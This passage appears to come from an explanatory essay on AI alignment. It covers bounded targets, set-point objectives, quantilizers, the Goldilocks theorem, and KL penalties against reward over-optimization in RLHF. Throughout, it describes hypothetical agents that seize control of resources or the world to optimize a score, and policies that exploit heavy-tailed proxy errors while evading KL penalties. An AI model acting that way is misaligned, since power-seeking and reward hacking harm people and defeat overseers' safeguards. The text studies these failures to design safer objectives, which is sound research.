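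A designer could also give an agent a limited target. Suppose a widget-making agent's options range from efficient manufacturing, which yields 15 widgets, to taking over the world, which yields 10⁶⁰. An agent that aims for as many widgets as possible will choose the takeover, but one that aims for exactly 15 seems to have no reason to.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, showed why it might. Let v be the number of widgets and let the score be −(v − 15)², which is highest at 15. The world is uncertain, so the agent maximizes the expected score. Expanding the square gives

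E[−(v − 15)²] = −Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)².

The agent can bring the last term to zero by running the factory sensibly, so that it makes 15 widgets on average, but the variance remains. If output typically varies by 2 in either direction, the expected score is −4. If the agent stockpiled parts, bought its suppliers and kept everyone else out of the factory, it might reduce the variation to 0.1 and score −0.01. An average of 15 is easy to achieve, but an extremely small variance is unusual and requires control over whatever affects output. Uncertainty about the count also adds to the variance, so the agent has a reason to keep checking that there are 15.

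Any score with a single peak, not just a squared one, penalizes variation around that peak. The effect is much weaker if the peak is flat. Suppose the agent scores 1 for making between 13 and 17 widgets and 0 otherwise, and output follows a bell curve centered on 15. With a standard deviation of 2, it succeeds 68% of the time. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.5 raises this to 99.994%, and further control can add at most 0.006 percentage points.

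A perfect maximizer would still pursue those last 0.006 points if doing so carried no penalty. Subtracting a thousandth of a point for each machine it controls would stop it, but only if the designer also penalized whatever it would use instead of machines. The remaining incentive might not matter for an agent with imperfect foresight and many other demands on its time. Flat targets are therefore a substantial improvement, though they mean giving up anything above the target.

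Living bodies regulate many quantities at once. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) writes this kind of objective as maximizing

−E[‖c + G‖^q],

where c lists how far each quantity starts from its set point, G lists the total changes to each, and ‖ ‖ measures the overall distance from the set points. With squared distances, one quantity that is off by 3 costs 9, while three quantities that are each off by 1 cost only 3. The agent therefore has a reason to attend to whatever it has neglected most. A one-sided variant penalizes deviations in only one direction, which suits a quantity like stored food.

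*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) argues that every animal can balance many objectives and that AI systems do it poorly, because designers usually add up weighted terms. Set points remove the incentive to push one quantity to an extreme, provided the agent pursues them. The small language models in earlier tests did not always do so. The formula also contains a variance for every quantity on the list, so an agent may have an incentive to control all of them.

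An objective that protects a list of things still allows the agent to use up anything not on the list. Setting a limited target doesn't prevent this. People have burned enormous amounts of coal to keep their homes near 20 degrees, a modest target with no reward for exceeding it. A designer who wanted to protect a forest would have to include it in the objective, and "keep the number of trees at its present level" would still allow the agent to replace the forest with a plantation.

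### Choosing at random from the better plans

The remaining proposals assume that the objective will be wrong and limit how much the agent can optimize it. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called one such agent a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem through the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it crashes the market.

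A quantilizer starts from a distribution of plans that its designers trust, such as the plans people would make for the same task. It ranks them by the objective and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. If q is 1, it imitates people. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that chooses the highest-scoring plan people might conceivably have made.

Quantilization's main attraction is a guarantee that doesn't depend on the objective. A quantilizer chooses any given plan with probability at most p/q, where p is the plan's probability in the trusted distribution. If one plan in a million from that distribution is destructive and q is 0.1, the chance of a destructive plan is at most one in 100,000, even if the objective ranks destructive plans highest. The average harm is likewise at most ten times that of the trusted plans.

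A quantilizer often gives up little performance. Suppose there are a million equally likely plans. Nearly half are worth 0.4, nearly half are worth 0.6, and one is destructive and worth 0. The objective mistakenly gives the destructive plan a score of 1 but scores the rest correctly. A maximizer always picks the destructive plan, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 gets 0.6 almost every time. According to *When to use quantilization*, Taylor also proved that if the designer caps how much more likely any plan can become, no rule that obeys the cap scores higher on the objective than a quantilizer.

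The sacrifice is larger when the best plans are very rare. If only one trusted plan in a trillion would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would have at most a one in 100 billion chance of choosing it. Setting q to one in a trillion would make the cure likely, but any plan with an original probability of at least one in a trillion could then be chosen with certainty without violating the guarantee.

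The guarantee also weakens with repeated use. An agent that takes a one-in-100,000 risk 100,000 times has a 63% chance of disaster. If it quantilizes each step separately instead of choosing a whole plan, the 1/q factors multiply. Twenty steps at q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence 10²⁰ times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, even though each step looks fairly ordinary.

A quantilizer's safety depends on its trusted distribution. People's plans mostly leave forests standing, so a distribution based on them contains information about existing structure that nobody had to write down. But if 1% of human factory plans poison a river and those plans are the most profitable, a quantilizer that ranks plans by profit with q = 0.01 will poison the river every time. A uniform distribution over outcomes would be much worse, because only a tiny fraction of outcomes are structured. Turner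 and Tadepalli's power-seeking results cover quantilizers that use a uniform distribution.

The bound still holds for a more capable quantilizer, which ranks the plans more accurately but can't make any of them more than 1/q times as likely. The weak point is the people who operate it, since lowering q loosens the bound and is the easiest way to get more out of a capable system. Cross and colleagues still conclude that their results favor designs of this kind over relying on training alone.

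### The Goldilocks theorem

Marklund and colleagues find that a proxy with very little information can still be useful if the agent optimizes it only weakly, and they call this result Goldilocks' Law.

The agent in the theorem starts from P₀, an even mixture of the best policies that reflect no knowledge of the environment or of people's preferences. It then chooses the mixture of policies P that maximizes

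λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P‖P₀).

The last term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over all policies of P ln(P/P₀). It penalizes the agent for moving away from the starting mixture. λ is the optimization pressure, and the solution is the Boltzmann optimizer from the railway example.

The theorem assumes that some of the starting policies sometimes turn out better than others. Then for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount and a level of pressure at which the agent does better than the starting mixture. This is because weak pressure helps whenever the proxy and true value are positively correlated across the starting policies, and a fraction of a bit is enough for a slight correlation.

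The million plans from the quantilizer example show what happens as the pressure increases.

| Pressure λ | Expected true value | Chance of the destructive plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.01% |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.6% |
| 30 | 0.45 | 25% |
| 40 | 0.03 | 95% |

The best λ is close to values that are disastrous. Someone who raised λ from 0 to 20 would see steady improvement, but doubling it to 40 would be disastrous. The theorem guarantees that a good λ exists for some proxy, but it doesn't show how to find that λ or how much would be gained by using it. It also doesn't cover every proxy. In Cross and colleagues' railway example, the proxy is slightly negatively correlated with human value across the four settings of the switches, so even the weakest optimization makes things worse.

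A setting that was safe for one agent can also become unsafe for a more capable one. If the agent discovered that the destructive plan could score 2 instead of 1, the chance of choosing it at λ = 20 would jump from 0.6% to over 99.99%. The quantilizer's chance of choosing it would not change, because that chance depends only on how the plans rank. Marklund and colleagues accept that limiting capability also limits how valuable an AI system can be, and they call for methods that reduce the risk without that loss of value.

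### When errors have heavy tails

Developers of language models already use a penalty like the one in the Goldilocks theorem. When they train a model with a learned measure of human approval as its reward, they usually subtract from that reward a multiple of the model's KL divergence from an earlier version of itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the most popular way to keep such a model from over-optimizing its reward.

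A KL penalty limits only an average, so a model can make a rare act far more common with little increase in the penalty. For example, raising the chance of an act from one in a million to one in a hundred adds only about 0.08 to the KL divergence. A quantilizer could make the same change only if its q were 0.0001 or less.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when error in a proxy reward defeats a penalty on KL divergence. They write the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. They prove that if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

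If the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² and a policy raises that probability to 10/t, the policy adds at least about 10 to the average proxy reward, whatever t is.

| t | Chance before | Chance after | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100 million | 0.0000002 |

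With a light-tailed error, such as one that exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ, the same trick requires a KL divergence of about 10 however large t is. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit if the true value has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They admit that errors in practice are probably not independent.

"Catastrophic" here means only that the true value ends up no better than the original policy's, a milder meaning than in Cross and colleagues' work. This happens because the new policy behaves like the old one except on rare occasions when it exploits an error. Kwa and colleagues found the same result for an agent that picks at random among all options above some proxy score, as a quantilizer does. If errors are heavy-tailed and independent of value, lowering q eventually selects for large errors.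 The limit on harm still holds, but the quantilizer ends up no more useful than the people it imitates.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models and found rewards consistent with light tails. When they searched for text that one of the models overrated, the best result was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. The models were small and dated from 2024 or earlier, and the tests measured rewards without measuring errors directly.

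Later experiments suggest that the penalty can help but doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a language model trained on an ordinary reward did much better with the penalty, but one trained on a reward designed not to overrate unfamiliar answers did better without it. *ARMOR* (2026) tested further training on a mathematics model that had already reached its peak. A very strong penalty discouraged good and bad changes alike, and penalizing distance from the original base model made performance deteriorate quickly. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) explains part of the difficulty. The penalty has to be weak for the model to improve much, but a weak penalty also permits large changes that make the best answers less likely.

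Replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence can address the problem of heavy-tailed rewards. Rényi divergence is a family of measures that can penalize large increases in probability more severely than KL does, and *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses it to prove guarantees that hold for such rewards. The most severe measure in the family depends only on the largest increase, which is the quantity a quantilizer caps.

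The ordinary KL penalty works poorly for physical objectives because their scores cover an enormous range. A complete shell of collectors around the Sun would capture about two billion times as much sunlight as reaches Earth. If the trusted policy had a one-in-a-trillion chance of building one, raising that chance to one in a million would increase the expected energy by about 2,000 times Earth's sunlight, with a KL divergence of roughly 0.00001. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this kind of failure. For captured energy, that would mean giving no credit beyond a fixed amount, such as what a city needs.
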